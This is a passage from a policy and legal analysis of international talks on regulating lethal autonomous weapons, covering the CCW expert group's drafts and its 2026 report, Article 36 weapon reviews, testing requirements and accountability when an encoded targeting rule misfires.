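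One compromise would require the commander to renew the authority to attack every six hours, or 40 times in ten days. At each renewal, somebody would have to check a new survey and judge whether the targets were still worth attacking. If the link failed, the drone would stop attacking when the current period ran out. Civilians would still have about a 26 percent chance of entering during any one period, so the interval would have to be shorter in busier places. IHL doesn't set this interval, but negotiators in Geneva could.

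### From informal meetings to a draft

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a text.

The Geneva talks early on produced guiding principles, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has reproduced. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles don't specify what a commander must check before launch, which made them easier for rival governments to accept.

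The group's 2023 report was more specific, listing limits on targets, duration and geographical scope. Later that year, the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It was to draft what a treaty might contain while leaving open whether there would be one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, produced a draft in 2024, which diplomats called the rolling text, and kept revising it.

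GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows how detailed the draft had become. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It would prohibit using such weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed ways to ensure it. States should limit:

- the types of targets
- how long the weapon operates
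- the area it operates in
- the number of engagements it can carry out by itself

The last three limits can be measured, while the limit on target types depends on a classifier. The draft also asked states to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly change its mission parameters without a person's involvement, and that someone could deactivate it in time or it could disable itself.

These were only recommendations, because the draft used "should" for all of them. It also gave no figures, so a state could have complied by setting a limit of ten minutes or ten days. But engineers would have known which controls to build, and a commander would have had to choose a value for each one.

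Support for turning the draft into a treaty was growing. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By 4 September 2026, more than 70 states supported this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

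### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement looked doubtful on the last day because of American and Russian opposition. The group adopted its report that night.

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers as those that can identify, select and attack a target with fatal results while no operator intervenes. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the paragraph in full.

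Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair stated several understandings for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended or what it mainly does. Under the Pentagon's directive, the test is whether a weapon has a mode intended for autonomous use. A drone that could attack by itself, but whose manual requires an operator's approval, could therefore escape senior review under the directive and still fall within paragraph 25. Aegis and Patriot would also fall within paragraph 25, since both can fire automatically at aircraft with people on board.

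The chair also dealt with targets that people choose in advance. If the people planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets". If they give the weapon a category and it selects the objects to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction between a drone hunting any tank of one model and a drone limited to six selected tanks.

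Without this understanding, a government could easily get around the text by arguing that a person who typed "tanks" into a menu had selected the targets. But the chair's words record how the group proceeded and are not part of the paragraph, and a state could contest them later.

Sari's main concern is a change in how the text describes a weapon's parts. The December draft covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, while the final version only requires them to be "operating together". In den Bosch told the group that the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors and computers, the parts that find and confirm a target may change from one strike to the next. So it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance, which matters for legal reviews.

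It is harder to determine exactly what the paragraphs on human control require. In den Bosch later summarized them for the parties at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

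Turkey gave more detail in a statement shortly before the report's adoption. The table compares the December draft with what these two accounts disclose.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Accounts of the September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, which Turkey reads as adding nothing to existing law |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | States should set all four | Neither account mentions them |
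| Changes to mission parameters | The weapon should not make significant ones without a person | Turkey insists that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorized |
| Legal reviews | States should conduct them | Turkey lists the paragraph among those that use "must" |

Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d) suggests that a rule about mission parameters remained in some form. A prohibition in paragraph 32 probably remained too, since the ICRC (2026) singled it out in the July draft as one to keep and Turkey still listed it in September. Judging by its place in the text, it appears to be the December ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

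The four limits may not all have stayed in the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Hankyoreh21 (2026), a South Korean magazine, reported that wording on human control and protection had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". None of these sources shows which of the four limits, if any, were removed, but In den Bosch would have had good reason to mention them if all four had remained.

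Losing the list would matter less to a careful commander than to an engineer or an investigator, because a commander who must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects will usually have to limit its area and time anyway. An investigator can check whether a time limit was set much more easily than whether the effects were foreseeable. The 2023 report, which the group also adopted by consensus, still lists limits on targets, duration and scope.

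Turkey also explained that it accepted the text only as a technical reference. In its view, "must" reflects obligations that each state already has, and references to control don't require constant human control at every phase of use. Other states can accept the same text and read it more strictly, so agreement on the wording hides some disagreement about the law.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

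The report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on binding rules.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that no convincing arguments supported extra restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise control. It also thought the weapons could reduce harm. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. China took a middle position, supporting continued work on developing rules if every party could accept the mandate.

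Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that separate national interpretations would weaken the law. Britain welcomed the September report but put more weight on keeping the consensus, and asked for a mandate with broad support. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, called the report a solid foundation for further work.

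The ICRC wanted more than the September text provided. In an August working paper written with a binding instrument in mind, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house or a bridge, by contrast, becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use. Limiting targets this way would make encoding easier, because a weapon would have to recognize a kind of object and which side it belonged to, but not work out what the enemy was doing with it.

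Estimates of support for binding rules vary. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, while The Straits Times put the number in favour at about 100. The figure of more than 70 includes only the states willing to negotiate from the rolling text.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is hostile to both governments.

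| When | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

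According to Løvold, Russia objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate". Thöni said the next two years should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate.

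ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

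The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners suggest, because Russia could have blocked the finished protocol in 2028 even if the experts had a mandate to negotiate it. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the experts are no longer instructed to include any.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Both treaties took effect without the United States, Russia or China. The states whose forces are most likely to use autonomous weapons take part in the CCW, where they can veto any agreement. A separate treaty could include the time and area limits that the CCW's parties couldn't agree on, but it probably wouldn't bind those states.

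Russia is right that IHL already applies, and no new treaty is needed to condemn the ten-day mission described above. But existing law is much less useful to an officer choosing between a two-hour and a twelve-hour time limit. Austria's worry that each country will reach its own answer is realistic here, particularly for allies who share a weapon. A single limit for all weapons would be a poor fix, since twelve hours may be safe at sea and reckless near a village. Negotiators could instead require every weapon to have a time limit and every commander to record why they chose that limit.

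### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, few publish the results, and no outside body checks them. The article does not bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Turkey, although Pentagon policy requires reviews.

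A reviewer normally asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it can be aimed at a military target and its effects limited. The answers for a rifle depend little on who will use it, but an autonomous weapon has some of the decisions a soldier would make built into it, so the reviewer has to examine those too.

Take the encoded constraint "do not attack within 500 metres of a hospital". A reviewer would have to find out:

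1. what the software actually tests, such as the distance from a point on a map or from a red cross in an image
2. what it does if the map is old or the image is unclear
3. who can change the distance or switch the rule off
4. how often it failed in tests that resembled the places where the force expects to use it

The reviewer may approve the weapon only for certain conditions, such as open country and missions of under an hour. Those conditions have to reach the people who write the rules of engagement, or a commander may send the weapon into a town without knowing that the review did not cover towns.

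The fourth question takes a lot of testing to answer. If testers show the weapon n objects that it must not attack and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error. The trials also have to be independent, so 100 photographs of each of 30 lorries would not count as 3,000 trials. In an area with 980 civilian objects, a weapon that only just met this standard would still attack about one of them.

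When a system learns in service, each update may change its error rate. If it updated nightly, testers would need to run another 3,000 trials each day. Under the December draft, the weapon shouldn't significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, and states should review changes that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

The provision on parameters wouldn't stop a drone with orders to attack tanks from gradually learning to treat more kinds of vehicle as tanks. It would then attack those vehicles too, even though its parameters had stayed the same. The provision on reviews covers this only if somebody measures the change. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before each mission, let it learn only between missions, and rerun a fixed set of tests before anyone loads the new version. The force would be somewhat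 less able to adapt to new decoys during a mission.

Another option is to review the limits on where and how long the weapon can operate, instead of the classifier that learns. If a weapon can operate only for ten minutes over an area with no civilians, its classifier can get much worse without making an attack unlawful. The ten-minute mission satisfied both sides of the legal dispute for the same reason. This approach stops working when civilians move into the area.

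Sari points out that the new wording of paragraph 25 could widen reviews considerably. If a drone attacks targets that a distant sensor found and another computer confirmed, the sensor and the computer might both count as parts of the weapon and need review. That would be a lot of work, and Sari isn't sure the experts intended it. But reviewing only the drone would miss an error like the one at Minab, where the outdated information came from a database.

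### A rule from 2028 and a strike in 2034

Suppose that in 2028 a programmer writes a rule that classifies any large tracked vehicle as a tank. The rule works well in tests because the test range has no tracked tractors. During a war in 2034, a commander sends the weapon over farmland, and it kills a family harvesting beets with a tracked tractor.

The programmer is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime. These crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the programmer didn't know about the commander, the war or the farm. In Stanislav Galić's case, the UN tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but ruled out simple negligence. A commander can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but a weapon isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

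Who answers therefore depends largely on what people knew:

| What people knew before the strike | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The manual warned about tractors, and the commander read it and used the weapon anyway | The commander, possibly for a war crime |
| Testers found the fault, and their superiors kept it from the units | The superiors, more likely under military discipline than for a war crime |
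| The programmer included tractors on purpose | The programmer, and anyone who knew and went ahead |
| Reasonable testing had not revealed the fault | Probably no individual |

The state's responsibility is separate from the programmer's. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation if it violates the Protocol. The victims' relatives wouldn't have to prove what the programmer knew or intended. But if everyone involved had taken all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the state could argue that it hadn't broken the law.

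The December draft would have required states to keep the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and to have effective ways of investigating possible violations. It also recommended controls that people can understand and training in the weapon's limitations. These measures would help most when a fault is already known, because a commander trained on the tractor problem can't later claim ignorance of it, but they would do nothing about a fault that nobody has found.

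The six years between the rule and the strike make such ignorance more likely. The programmer may have left, the contractor may have merged, and the reason for the rule may be recorded only in a comment in the code. The broad missile criteria in Patriot's software had a similar history, and the crew that shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 had no part in choosing them.

A force could reduce this problem by giving each encoded constraint an owner and an expiry date. If the tank rule expired after two years, an officer serving in 2034 would have had to renew it before the weapon could fly. Investigators could then ask that officer whether anyone had checked the rule against the vehicles local farmers used.
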